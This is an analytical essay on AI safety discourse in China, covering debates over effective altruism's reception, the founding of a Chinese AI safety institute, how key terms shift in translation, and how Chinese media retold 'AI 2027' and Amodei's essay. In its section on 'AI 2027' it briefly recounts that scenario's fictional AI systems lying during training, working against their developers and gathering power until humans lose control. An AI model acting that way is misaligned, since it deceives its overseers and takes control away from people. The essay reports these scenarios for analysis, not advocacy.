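One commenter said that the April post gave almost no evidence and asked for links, for example to Chinese newspapers. The criticism was fair, since Lao Mein was reporting conversations with coworkers and a look through some forums, and later admitted that the forums run by Tianxia were invite-only. Lao Mein promised a post with many citations on why altruism suits China badly, but the two 2023 posts rest on personal experience.

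Another commenter, who had not lived in China since 2015, replied that such a large country contains many points of view. The commenter knew plenty of young Chinese people who cared about equality and altruism, and added that these concerns are not mainstream in the West either. The commenter had recently given an interview on AI safety to *Sanlian Life Week* (三联生活周刊), a well-known news magazine. The interview had passed 100,000 views on WeChat, all the comments were positive, and a few readers had got in touch to say they were interested in AI safety or effective altruism.

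The interview is good evidence that AI safety could attract a large general audience in China in early 2023, but weaker evidence that readers agreed, because the magazine already had a large following and WeChat lets an account choose which comments to display. It hardly contradicts Lao Mein, who had said that people were receptive to the subject and then forgot about it. The only evidence it offers against the claim that effective altruism repels people is that a few readers asked about the movement.

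A third commenter expected Chinese readers to be receptive to altruism. Party campaigns praise selfless contribution, and the commenter had heard a popular podcaster quote a classical line about worrying before the rest of the world worries. Lao Mein answered that parents and teachers regularly tell children this is all play-acting. Someone else suggested a narrower reason for the distrust, that many families remember being cheated by people who claimed to be morally superior. If so, people would object more to those who advertise their altruism than to altruism itself.

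Some replies explained the lack of a field without mentioning culture. One commenter said roughly ten people had been trying to build the field for a few years, with too little money and too few skilled colleagues. Under the May post, another attributed the lack almost entirely to the language barrier, and expected Chinese audiences to be about as receptive as Western ones once someone presented the arguments competently. Lao Mein disagreed, arguing that Chinese leaders would trust their own experts over foreigners and that "there is no Chinese Eliezer Yudkowsky".

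### What happened next

Lao Mein turned out to be wrong about the experts. Within days of the May post, several prominent Chinese scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A commenter on the post later asked whether this had changed Lao Mein's mind.

In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents to trace its origins. A small group of Chinese scientists were already worried about AI's risks in the late 2010s. They and others then met foreign colleagues at conferences, signed joint statements with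 them and attended the British government's AI safety summit in 2023. In response to remarks by Tegmark at a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists said they would welcome a Chinese institute. The people behind the association include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

This strongly supports Todd's view that contact between experts should come first. It also fits Lao Mein's claim that Beijing listens to its experts. Concordia AI has continued to work this way. Its *AI Safety in China* reported that it held a forum in Shanghai in July 2026, where Yoshua Bengio spoke alongside Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet.

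The expert route has achieved less on policy within China. As of June 2025, the new association mainly represented China abroad and did not test AI models itself, although some of its members did. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mostly to gain a role in international discussions.

Yao taught at American universities for decades and didn't need a Chinese edition of Bostrom, but a student or a journalist might. The success of the expert route is therefore little evidence of how to reach people who don't read English, and it doesn't show that translation was a waste of effort.

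jskatt's advice on what to translate has held up better than the plan to begin with effective altruism. Chinese research on alignment was growing by 2023 and included long surveys of alignment methods and a test of whether language models would help with weapons or cyberattacks. Researchers could work on these problems without joining a foreign moral movement.

Todd's fear of lock-in is harder to assess because nobody ran the mass campaign he warned against. The closest evidence comes from books that commercial publishers translated on their own initiative. Bostrom's book had been on sale in China for three years when Todd wrote, and nobody seems to have documented any lasting harm from it. But most of these books are about AI, so they are a poor guide to how Chinese readers would have received effective altruism.

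## How key terms change in Chinese

Benjamin Todd's worry about wording mostly concerned effective altruism, but AI risk terms also shift in meaning when translated into Chinese. How much readers notice is largely unknown. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving two groups of Chinese readers the same passage with one term changed and asking what they think the passage claims. The evidence consists of translators' notes, specialists' arguments, and a few cases where Chinese writers read something into a term that isn't in Bostrom's argument.

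### 安全: safety and security

The Chinese word 安全, made up of 安 ("calm") and 全 ("whole"), covers both "safety" and "security". Wiktionary translates 安全第一 as "safety comes first" and 安全检查 as "security check". English speakers usually use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from people who mean harm, but "AI safety" and "AI security" both normally become 人工智能安全.

The Chinese word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", so anyone translating it into English has to choose. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses 安全 throughout. In a note to the full English version, the translators explain that they wrote "security" everywhere because choosing case by case would involve too much subjective judgement. The English text therefore uses "security" even when discussing machines that turn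 on their makers, which Western writers usually call a safety problem.

The translators of the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) mostly chose "safety" rather than "security", because they thought the standard was mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems. The Chinese drafters had used "security" in their own English title.

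The standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed types of risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come at the top of the list. Readers could not infer these criteria from either English translation of 安全, "safety" or "security". A Chinese reader who knows the word from rules like these might think an expert in AI安全 is someone who stops chatbots from producing forbidden content. A government think tank's white paper, translated in DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper”* (2019), uses the word even more broadly, counting unemployment among the risks to 安全 and listing the monitoring of public opinion as one of AI's uses in providing it.

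Western readers have already disagreed over this. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on 人工智能安全. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw it as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers agreed on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. China Media Project replied that ten of the signatories had also contributed to the standard, so the pledge probably put political security first. This suspicion is reasonable, but a company can work on both censorship and catastrophic risks, and the term covers both.

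Zhao (2026), in *Not All anquan Is the Same*, wants Chinese engineers to stop using 安全 for both safety and security. Zhao would keep it for safety and use 安保, a word familiar from the protection of embassies and their staff, for security. Britain announced a change of mission in 2025 by renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but a literal Chinese translation would hide the change. Similarly, "security-informed safety" becomes something like "safety-informed safety". Zhao also imagines engineers reviewing a self-driving car. If their documents call every danger a 安全 problem, they may check thoroughly for hazards on the road and never ask whether a hacker could install a software update that changes what the car perceives. This is plausible, but Zhao didn't test it on engineers. Zhao also concedes that laws and standards have already established the old usage.

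Using one word for both safety and security may do less harm to Bostrom's argument than it does in discussions of cars. Zhao's rule of thumb is that safety concerns a system harming its surroundings, and security concerns the surroundings harming the system. By this rule, a rogue superintelligence is a safety problem. But it would also plan, conceal its intentions and look for weaknesses, as engineers expect an attacker to do. English speakers also sometimes use the two terms interchangeably, as Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) complain in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*.

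### 强人工智能 and 通用人工智能: two names for AGI

强人工智能 means "strong AI", a phrase from the American philosopher John Searle. Searle used it for the view, which he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. The Chinese computer scientist Li (2024), in *Theory of Cognitive Relativity*, stays close to this meaning. Li defines strong AI as conscious AI, so a conscious machine with the intelligence of a bee would qualify, while an AGI that could do everything people do would be "weak" if it lacked consciousness. Li complains that people constantly confuse strong AI with AGI.

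Liu and colleagues use 强人工智能 ("strong artificial intelligence") in their Chinese title and "artificial general intelligence" in the English one. They write that the concept of AGI emphasises consciousness, and they name 自主意识的不可控性, "the uncontrollability of autonomous consciousness", as one source of danger. They also borrow Bostrom's "treacherous turn", but say it happens once AI surpasses people in every ability and is conscious.

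Bostrom's argument only requires a machine that can predict what its makers will do and plan around it. The machine doesn't need to have experiences or want anything in the way a person does, just as a chess program can set a trap without such wants.

Once consciousness is part of the argument, a reader can dismiss the danger by denying that machines will ever be conscious. When Harari spoke in Beijing in July 2017 about inorganic beings replacing humans, the sociologist Yu Hai answered in Wenhui Bao (2017), a Shanghai newspaper, that the claim was completely invalid unless the machines had consciousness. Ye Liangfang, a law professor, argues in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is AI a fit subject of criminal responsibility?") that AI with a human mind is fundamentally impossible, so AI cannot be a criminal. It is sensible for a law professor to ask whether AI could have a mind, since punishment presupposes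 someone who can suffer it. But Ye's argument would not answer Bostrom, because something that no court could punish might still be dangerous. A critic could argue that a machine without consciousness would never become capable enough to be a threat, but that separate claim needs its own defence.

The closest thing to a test of this term is a 2021 survey with 1,032 valid responses, reported in Zeng and Sun's *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023). The questionnaire defined strong AI entirely by what it could do, but some respondents still said it was impossible because consciousness and emotions were "key to Strong AI" and machines could not have them. The definition evidently didn't stop everyone from associating the term with consciousness and emotions. But all the respondents got the same term, so the survey can't show that 通用人工智能 would have produced different answers. The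 association also exists in English. IBM's *What is strong AI?* (2021) treats strong AI and AGI as the same thing and describes it as having self-awareness equal to a human's.

通用人工智能, "general" or "general-purpose" AI, has fewer of these connotations, but translators disagree about how capable a system it implies. A translator's note in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. Two of the centre's own China specialists, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, disagree. They told Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the characters.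 The AI researcher Pei Wang had also proposed 通用人工智能 for the same concept. This evidence is stronger than the translator's note, though brackets show only that a writer equates the terms, and people use "AGI" loosely too. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* quotes a state newspaper's definition, a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", but a system could have some of each and still be far less capable than a human.

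The translation of 通用人工智能 can change how alarming a Chinese document looks abroad. China's 2026 five-year plan includes the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore paths for developing" 通用人工智能. The LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* interpreted this as a commitment to AGI, and called it strange that the plan gave something so momentous less than half a sentence in 140 pages. A commenter preferred the translation "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which makes the brief mention unsurprising.

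"Superintelligence" (超级智能) has carried over into Chinese more easily, but its usage also varies. Li counts AlphaGo as 超级人工智能 ("super AI") because it surpasses people at one game. A reader used to that meaning could reasonably think that superintelligence has existed since 2016 without causing harm.

### 对齐: alignment

Chinese AI researchers translate "alignment" as 对齐, which combines 对, "to match up", and 齐, "even" or "level". Lingoland's *词汇 alignment 在中文的含义*, a dictionary page, gives 对齐 for putting things in a straight line, and 一致 and 协调 for agreement between people. 对齐 is also the word processor command for lining up text, and office slang in technology companies for getting colleagues to agree on a plan. A newcomer could easily imagine AI alignment as a routine adjustment to a visible line, though nobody has such a line for human values.

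A few dated texts show 对齐, "alignment", spreading, though nobody seems to have counted its use. In 2023, Beijing's city government called for work on 人类意图对齐, "alignment with human intent", and the publisher of Brian Christian's book put 人机对齐, "human–machine alignment", on the cover. By July 2024, 对齐 could stand alone in the Chinese title of *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). Ji, Qiu and colleagues still explained the term in the abstract, using 一致, "consistent", to describe the aim of making an AI's behaviour consistent with human intentions and values.

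Some Chinese researchers have used "alignment" more narrowly. *OpenEval* (2024), a set of tests for Chinese language models, puts bias, profanity and sexism under "alignment" and the tendency to seek power under "safety". Bostrom thinks a misaligned machine is dangerous because it would seek power, so someone who learned the word from these tests would miss the danger he had in mind. The researchers found no Chinese tests for power-seeking and had to machine-translate English ones.

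The Chinese word may get too much of the blame for this. *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, an English-language forum post, points out that people use "alignment" both for making an AI do what its owner intends and for giving it good goals. These differ because a perfectly obedient AI could serve a terrible owner. In *Value Alignment Is a Pseudo-Concept*, Wang, a researcher at the technology company Tencent, goes further, with an objection that applies equally in Chinese and English. Wang would rather talk of deliberation, because alignment is "an engineering verb" that assumes a fixed target and people have never agreed on their values.

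### 失控 and 末日论: loss of control and doom

失控 combines "lose" and "control". It commonly describes a skidding car or an uncontrolled epidemic, and it works as a verb with the machine as its subject, as in AI失控了 ("the AI went out of control"). This suggests a breakdown, whereas Bostrom and Russell worry about a machine that works extremely well towards a goal people did not want. 失控 is also the Chinese title of *Out of Control* (1994) by the American writer Kevin Kelly, which was popular in the Chinese technology industry. In the book, Kelly mostly admires systems that have no central control.

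The opposite, 可控 ("controllable"), has a separate meaning in policy. The white paper that DigiChina translated calls for "secure and controllable" chips, sensors and algorithms so that China does not depend on foreign suppliers. The journal that published Liu and colleagues placed their paper under the heading of AI 安全 and 自主可控 development, where 自主 means that China relies on its own technology. In their abstract, 自主 describes the machine's "autonomous" consciousness. A promise of controllable AI may therefore be about who makes the chips rather than whether anyone could switch the system off.

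末日论 combines 末日, "last day", with 论, "theory" or "doctrine". The suffix presents a worry as a position that someone holds, and it often appears in labels for positions the speaker rejects, such as 中国威胁论, the "China threat theory". 末日 also brings to mind disaster films and the Last Judgement. The label sounds like a prediction that the end is coming, so it doesn't suit someone like Ord, who only estimates probabilities. The English word "doomer" has much the same effect.

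### Existential risk and effective altruism

Todd's example of a bad rendering of "existential risk" was 生存危机, "survival crisis". It differs by one character from 生化危机, "biochemical crisis", the Chinese title of *Resident Evil*, a series of video games about zombies, though Todd did not report anyone being misled by the resemblance. A more ordinary problem is that 危机 suggests a crisis already under way, and newspapers use 生存危机 for companies close to bankruptcy. 生存风险, "survival risk", conveys the element of chance. 存在风险, "existence risk", is more literal but sounds philosophical, because 存在主义 means existentialism. 灭绝风险, "extinction risk", is the clearest of these terms, but it leaves out the permanent tyranny that Ord's definition includes.

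The political sound that bothered Todd in 有效利他主义 (effective altruism) comes from the last two characters, 主义, which also end the Chinese words for Marxism and socialism. Dropping them leaves 有效利他 ("effectively benefiting others"), which sounds less like a doctrine but still hints at self-sacrifice.

### One sentence in two translations

The statement that several prominent Chinese scientists signed in May 2023 begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Ji and colleagues translate this as 减轻人工智能带来的灭绝风险应该成为全球优先考虑的问题. An equally defensible translation is 降低人工智能导致人类灭绝的风险，应当成为全球优先事项.

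| English | Ji and colleagues | Alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mitigating | 减轻, "lightening" | 降低, "lowering" |
| extinction | 灭绝, "extinction" | 人类灭绝, "human extinction" |
| from AI | 带来的, "that AI brings" | 导致, "AI causing" |
| a global priority | 优先考虑的问题, "an issue to consider first" | 优先事项, "a priority matter" |

Translated back into English, the published version says roughly that the world should give priority to considering how to lighten the extinction risk that AI brings. The alternative says that lowering the chance of AI causing human extinction should be a priority for the world. Under a strict reading of the published version, a government could comply by discussing the risk without reducing it. The alternative more plainly calls for reducing the risk, and it specifies human extinction, which the English only implies. 减轻 ("lighten") is also the verb for easing a burden or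 a symptom, so it fits extinction poorly, since people can make extinction less likely but hardly milder.

The largest change in the claim comes from 考虑 ("consider"), a word too ordinary to appear in any glossary of AI terms. Most readers would probably still take both versions as the same warning, and the difference might not show up in a survey.

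## Newsletters and WeChat accounts that retell Western essays

Most people who bring Western essays to Chinese readers have more freedom than a translator, because they cut dozens of pages to a few phone screens and choose what to leave out. The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) prompted at least nine Chinese articles, videos and discussion threads within days of its release in April 2025. The only complete Chinese translation known from that time was credited to Google's Gemini 2.5 and had 105 views.

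### Who does the retelling

The Alignment Newsletter is the most specialised of these channels. Rohin Shah started it in 2018, while he was a PhD student at Berkeley, to summarise and comment on new alignment research. By May 2022 the English edition had more than 2,600 subscribers. Xiaohu Zhu kept the Chinese translation up to date with the English edition. The translations appeared on the newsletter's English-language website, so a Chinese student would probably have had to know about the newsletter already to find them. No figures for Chinese readers seem to be public.

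Concordia AI publishes in Chinese as 安远AI. Besides the translations for its lectures, it writes its own reports, including a long 2023 report on the risks and governance of the most advanced models. This work is for people with a professional interest in AI.

AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), two WeChat accounts about AI, are much larger, with millions of followers. Mainstream websites regularly republish their articles. They mostly cover new models, research and company news, so a follower may come across an essay on human extinction among those articles.

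AI Era summarised "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the day after it came out. The account compared the power of AI to a sword of Damocles. It described Amodei as "gentle and elegant", although he campaigns to stop American companies selling advanced chips to China.

### How one article spread

AI Era was just as quick with *AI 2027*, publishing an article on WeChat on 4 April 2025, less than a day after the scenario's release. In the headline, it announced that the doomsday timeline had arrived and that humans would become NPCs, the background characters in a video game. Sina Finance, a large financial website, and The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state media outlet, then republished the article. Readers of these two much broader publications therefore also missed whatever AI Era's editors had left out.

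The headline gave the length of *AI 2027* as 76 pages, but it has 71. Several other Chinese posts repeated the mistake and picked out the same milestones, so their writers were probably copying from one another. Counts of Chinese coverage can therefore mislead, since ten articles may reflect only two or three independent decisions about what to include.

### The timeline without China

AI Era's article opens with a short timeline. The table lists it alongside the original's section headings, up to where the scenario splits into two endings.

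| Date | Heading in *AI 2027* | AI Era's timeline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2025 | Stumbling Agents | – |
| Late 2025 | The World's Most Expensive AI | The most expensive AI yet, at 10^27 operations |
| Early 2026 | Coding Automation | Programming becomes automated |
| Mid-2026 | China Wakes Up | – |
| Late 2026 | AI Takes Some Jobs | AI replaces some jobs |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 Never Finishes Learning | – |
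| February 2027 | China Steals Agent-2 | – |
| March 2027 | Algorithmic Breakthroughs | A breakthrough in algorithms; Agent-2 is born |
| April 2027 | Alignment for Agent-3 | – |
| May 2027 | National Security | – |
| June 2027 | Self-improving AI | AI improves itself and catches up with human researchers |
| July 2027 | The Cheap Remote Worker | AGI arrives |
| August 2027 | The Geopolitics of Superintelligence | – |
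| September 2027 | Agent-4, the Superhuman AI Researcher | Agent-4 overtakes human AI researchers |
| October 2027 | Government Oversight | – |

AI Era adds an entry for December 2027, in which a system called Agent-5 is gathering power and humans have a few months left in control. The entry comes from the darker of the two endings; in the other, people slow down and keep control.

The retelling omits all three entries that are mainly about China or its rivalry with the United States. In the first, China's leader nationalises AI research and pools it under a fictional company, DeepCent. In the second, set in February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. In the third, set in August, the White House has asked the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres, while hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan.

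These events explain why nobody stops in the original. In September, researchers at the fictional American company OpenBrain find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. Some want to shelve it, but OpenBrain's rival DeepCent is only two months behind, and in the darker ending a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. *AI 2027* describes people who see a warning and carry on because they fear losing a race. AI Era's timeline leaves out DeepCent, so it reads as if better AI simply leads to humans losing control.

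The April entry on alignment is also missing, although it has little to do with China. In it, OpenBrain's researchers catch Agent-3 lying less and less often during training and cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. This is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, and is arguably the most important idea in the scenario for a reader new to the subject.

AI Era dropped eight of the timeline's fifteen entries, including all three about China. Cutting eight at random would remove all three about one time in eight (8/15 × 7/14 × 6/13 ≈ 0.12). Editors don't cut at random, and it's hard to see why one who was short of space would drop the story's main conflict, but the timeline alone is weaker evidence of a political motive than it looks.

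The shortening also introduced errors. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 is already in training in January, and the new system in March is Agent-3. AI Era had dropped January and February, so it moved Agent-2's creation to March. It also turned OpenBrain's July announcement that it had achieved AGI into the arrival of AGI.

### Duff's count of 61 sources

Calvin Duff's study for AI Frontiers (May 2026) covers far more than one article. Duff is a British diplomat on sabbatical who was last posted to Hong Kong, after two years of training in Cantonese and written Chinese. Duff's supervisor, Oliver Guest, suggested the idea. Guest also co-wrote the history of China's AI safety institute with Scott Singer and Karson Elmgren. Duff welcomes the circulation of these ideas in China, which is a reason to check the labels attached to the study's counts, though not to distrust the counts themselves.

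The study covers 61 mainland sources on four essays.

| Essay | Chinese articles | Likely total readership | Share mentioning US–China competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |
| "Situational Awareness" | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |
| "AI 2027" | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |
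| All four | 61 | Not given | 43% |

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more than 100,000. The readership totals presumably come from adding up views, so someone who opened three articles would count as three readers. A million separate readers would be a large audience for an essay about AI risk, but only about one in a thousand of China's more than one billion internet users.

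Duff suggests that the later essays got more coverage because advanced AI had become a bigger subject in China, perhaps partly due to DeepSeek's success in early 2025. This is plausible, but four essays are too few to show a trend, and differences between them may also have affected coverage. *AI 2027* tells a dated, thriller-like story, and Amodei runs one of the world's best-known AI companies. "Superintelligence Strategy" is about deterrence between states, a subject Duff thinks is more sensitive and less interesting to people who follow technology.

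Coverage of "Situational Awareness" came in two waves, the second about a year after publication, when its author, Leopold Aschenbrenner, was running a hedge fund that reported high returns. Those later articles are evidence of interest in Aschenbrenner, but their readers may have wanted investment tips more than an argument about superintelligence.

The financial outlets Sina Finance, Xueqiu (a site for investors), *21st Century Business Herald* and Wall Street News all covered the four essays extensively. State-linked bodies covered them much less. Duff found only pieces in The Paper on "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology", and a discussion of "Superintelligence Strategy" by a state-backed think tank. Duff concludes that the Chinese state has no settled message on the kind of AI these essays describe, which leaves room for foreign ideas.

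The most striking result is that 60% of the articles on "AI 2027" mentioned US–China competition, compared with 18% of those on "The Adolescence of Technology", though this rests on few articles. If each article covered only one essay, about 42 covered these two, or roughly 21 each. The percentages then correspond to 12 or 13 articles on "AI 2027" and about four on "The Adolescence of Technology". A gap this large would rarely occur by chance if the articles were independent, but these writers copied from one another.

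The essays probably explain part of it. The plot of *AI 2027* is hard to retell without mentioning China, whereas Amodei sorts the dangers into five groups and discusses authoritarian governments mainly in one of them, so a short summary could leave China out unintentionally. English summaries of the same length would be the natural comparison, but Duff did not collect any. One example, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), condensed the essay into a handful of warnings and did include China, quoting Amodei's view that its government "operates a high-tech surveillance state".

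### From softer words to missing passages

In the mildest omission that AI Frontiers describes, the WeChat account 硅星GenAI wrote about "misuse for seizing power" in general terms, where Amodei had named the Chinese government. This may not be an omission, because Amodei's own subtitle for that part of the essay is about misuse for seizing power, and a hurried writer could have produced the same sentence by copying it.

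A Chinese headhunting firm went further in its translation and replaced "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) with "large state entities". The change must have been deliberate, because someone had to decide that the term was a problem and choose a substitute.

The nearly complete translation by Wall Street News, also known in English as Wallstreetcn, is the most revealing case. Duff found only the paragraph on the Party missing. An English version on the investment app Longport, Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test* (2026), has more gaps. Its English is clumsy and translates the title of an earlier Amodei essay in several ways, so its exact wording is a poor guide to the Chinese. Longport's copy may also differ from the one Duff read. Omissions are easier to check than wording, because the blogger thezvi quoted and summarised much of the original in *On The Adolescence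 of Technology*.

Amodei lists four ways AI could strengthen a dictatorship: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic planning. Wallstreetcn cut surveillance from its version without correcting the text that refers to it. The item on planning still mentions three earlier methods, although only two remain, and a later passage refers to surveillance as part of the list.

Amodei then ranks those who might misuse AI in this way, starting with the most worrying. As thezvi summarises the original, the Communist Party comes first, democracies with strong AI second, other autocracies third and AI companies fourth. The Chinese translation cuts the entry on the Party and begins with the democracies, but keeps the statement that the list is in order of severity. Taken literally, this means that Amodei fears democracies most, though the surrounding text argues for arming democracies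 against autocracies. The translation also omits Amodei's remark that the Chinese themselves are the people most likely to suffer from the Party's use of AI.

The third gap is in the passage where Amodei argues against selling chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Party. Wallstreetcn's version omits the sentences that name the buyer, so the next part criticises the arguments for "this sale" without any earlier mention of a sale.

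Wallstreetcn's translation keeps Amodei's claims that China is several years behind the United States in mass-producing advanced chips and that there is no reason to give its AI industry a boost. It also keeps his description of Taiwan as a democracy worth defending, and even his suggestion that dictatorship may become unacceptable as a form of government once powerful AI exists. In its own introduction, Wallstreetcn points out that Amodei wants strict controls on chip exports.

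### Does neutral mean sympathetic?

According to AI Frontiers, the overwhelming pattern in the Chinese coverage is "serious, sympathetic engagement", and its first evidence is that 85% of the sources, about 52 of 61, were neutral. But Duff counts a source as neutral if it takes no position on the essay, so a neutral source has not expressed sympathy. Duff does not say how many of the other nine or so agreed with the essay and how many attacked it.

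AI Era's article on *AI 2027* opens with a headline about doomsday and an alarming timeline, but ends by reporting that some experts find the scenario neither scientific nor realistic. It quotes critics such as Ali Farhadi, who heads the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. It also calls some of the team's views quite extreme, citing Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier estimate of a 70% chance that AI will destroy humanity. A careful reader could call the article neutral or mildly sceptical, but hardly sympathetic.

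Technology accounts also have a commercial reason to be neutral. They have to publish constantly, and a summary of a dramatic American essay is quick to write and likely to attract clicks. Arguing with the essay takes longer and requires knowing the subject. Wallstreetcn presented Amodei's essay to investors, placing its forecast of 10–20% annual economic growth and the prospect of AI companies worth $30 trillion next to the warnings.

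Choosing sources by essay adds another bias, because an editor who thought "AI 2027" was silly could ignore it and would then not appear among the 61. A better test would be to look at how the same accounts treat Western sceptics such as Andrew Ng. If AI Era summarises them just as politely, its politeness to Amodei is weak evidence of what its editors believe. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

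Some of the coverage was warm, like AI Era's portrait of Amodei. The most vivid line that Duff quotes, about a car going off a cliff, comes from a Zhihu user. The 85% figure does show that Chinese technology media did not treat these essays as foreign propaganda or as a joke, even though an American essay that calls the Communist Party a threat would have been easy to mock.

Duff also thinks Western diplomats and researchers can now assume that Chinese participants in talks on AI know the basic arguments, at least if they follow technology. The articles were certainly available to such people, but view counts do not show whether the readers were engineers at leading AI companies, civil servants or students.

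### Self-censorship, orders or taste

A general ban is unlikely, since anyone in China can open even the *AI 2027* website, which presents a scenario where Chinese AI betrays the Party. The remaining explanations are the two Duff gives, caution and readers' taste, and narrower orders about particular texts. Individual cases can help show which explanation fits.

Wallstreetcn cut the parts that name the Party or describe mass surveillance but kept the long passages on nuclear deterrence, Ukraine and drone warfare. An editor who found geopolitics dull would have shortened those passages, so taste does not explain the cuts. Nor does it explain why the headhunting firm wrote "large state entities" instead of "CCP", since the phrase is safer for the firm but no more interesting to readers.

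A specific order is also an unlikely explanation for the omissions, at least for *AI 2027*. AI Era published within a day, which left officials little time to notice a long English scenario and send out instructions. The China entries were also already missing from the timeline before The Paper, the outlet most exposed to state direction, republished it. Two days later a columnist on Tencent News, a very large platform, kept the entry about China waking up in mid-2026 and joked that China had already woken up ahead of schedule. The columnist left out the rivalry between the US and China, but if there was an order to suppress that entry, it hadn't reached Tencent.

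Standing rules are harder to rule out. Editors in China know from experience which subjects cause trouble, and large outlets may have internal guidelines that outsiders never see. An editor who follows a company rule against criticising the Party isn't choosing freely, even without an order about Amodei.

Coverage of *AI 2027* was similarly cautious in the first few days. A post on Juejin, a site for programmers, covered the arms race, the theft of the model and Taiwan, but its title called the scenario science fiction. It had 24 views two weeks later. A personal blog discussed the scenario's Chinese espionage at length but called China 东大, roughly "Big East", a common online nickname. The blog runs on WordPress, which is difficult to host on the mainland, so the blogger may live elsewhere. People with small audiences or outside the country risk less by writing about these subjects.

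The reasons for other omissions are unclear. Someone uploaded 46 minutes of a three-hour American interview about *AI 2027* to Bilibili with Chinese subtitles. The excerpt stops before the part on the race with China, which looks like caution, but it also stops before the part on misalignment. Subtitling three hours is a lot of work, so the uploader may have translated only the beginning for that reason.

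The evidence points to self-censorship where a writer changed a word or cut a passage about the Party from an otherwise full text. It is much weaker for short summaries, where lack of space, copying or taste would often lead to the same result. Interviews with the editors could settle some of these cases, but none seem to be public.

### The Sanders panel and later coverage

In April 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on existential risk from AI with two prominent Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Duff describes a high-profile Chinese commentary on the event that several websites carried. It stressed Sanders's fears about existential risk and his proposal for an international treaty like Cold War nuclear agreements.

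Like Amodei, Sanders talked about human extinction, but he treated Chinese experts as partners and proposed an agreement with China instead of a race against it, so an editor had nothing to soften. Extinction was evidently a publishable subject in the spring of 2026, and the trouble with Amodei's essay was what it said about the Party. But the commentary doesn't show that Chinese editors shared Sanders's fears, since they had other reasons to welcome an American senator's call for cooperation with China.

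Nobody appears to have repeated Duff's count for essays published since May 2026. A later example is ShanghaiTech University's *从 AGI 到 ASI* ("From AGI to ASI", or artificial superintelligence), which summarised research by a Google DeepMind team for Chinese readers in July 2026. It describes AGI as having gone within a decade from fringe science fiction to a central engineering goal of the world's leading laboratories.

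The university's summary treats superintelligence as a serious possibility but describes a less sudden arrival than Bostrom did. The step beyond AGI, according to the summary, will probably be a series of scientific advances made by AI systems themselves, with continuing effects on society, rather than a single "intelligence explosion". The summary identifies computing power and better algorithms as drivers of progress, and data shortages, energy limits and the difficulty of abstract reasoning as obstacles. Systems may become harder to improve as they advance, which Bostrom would call rising recalcitrance. The summary also lists alignment and the testing of such systems among the challenges ahead.

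## What readers say on Zhihu and Bilibili and in surveys

Chinese technology accounts mostly summarised *AI 2027* without taking sides, but readers on Zhihu discussed it actively. On 4 April 2025, within a day of its release, a Zhihu user asked what people thought of its predictions. The question drew at least 36 answers, 238 followers and 155,480 views. This was by far the largest measurable audience among the nine items found in a review of early Chinese coverage, mostly from 4 to 7 April.

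### What Zhihu users made of *AI 2027*

Some of the answers engaged with the scenario's reasoning. The user Hu Yiming accepted that AI might advance quickly but questioned the scenario's assumptions about how hard alignment is. Hu saw the scenario as part of an "AGI Manhattan consensus" among people around OpenAI, and warned against developing AGI as closed software. Zhang Shengwu thought political instability and human behaviour could upset both the timeline and the prospects for alignment. Arima Kana was also critical, but took the scenario more seriously because of Daniel Kokotajlo's record of accurate predictions.

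Others dismissed the forecast as "semi-science fiction" and suspected that it was written to influence American policy. Readers who can't check the technical claims can reasonably ask about motives. But a forecast written to persuade Washington could still be accurate, so this suspicion is no reason to think that people will keep control of AI.

Many commenters objected that the scenario cast China as the enemy, and some were angry. One claimed that 28% of OpenAI's staff were Chinese immigrants and asked why its former employees hated China. A few wanted Beijing to "reunite with Taiwan" or take a harder line with the United States. These readers argued about the scenario's rivalry between countries rather than its dangerous AI. An editor who saw the thread would have had a reason besides censorship to leave China out of a summary.

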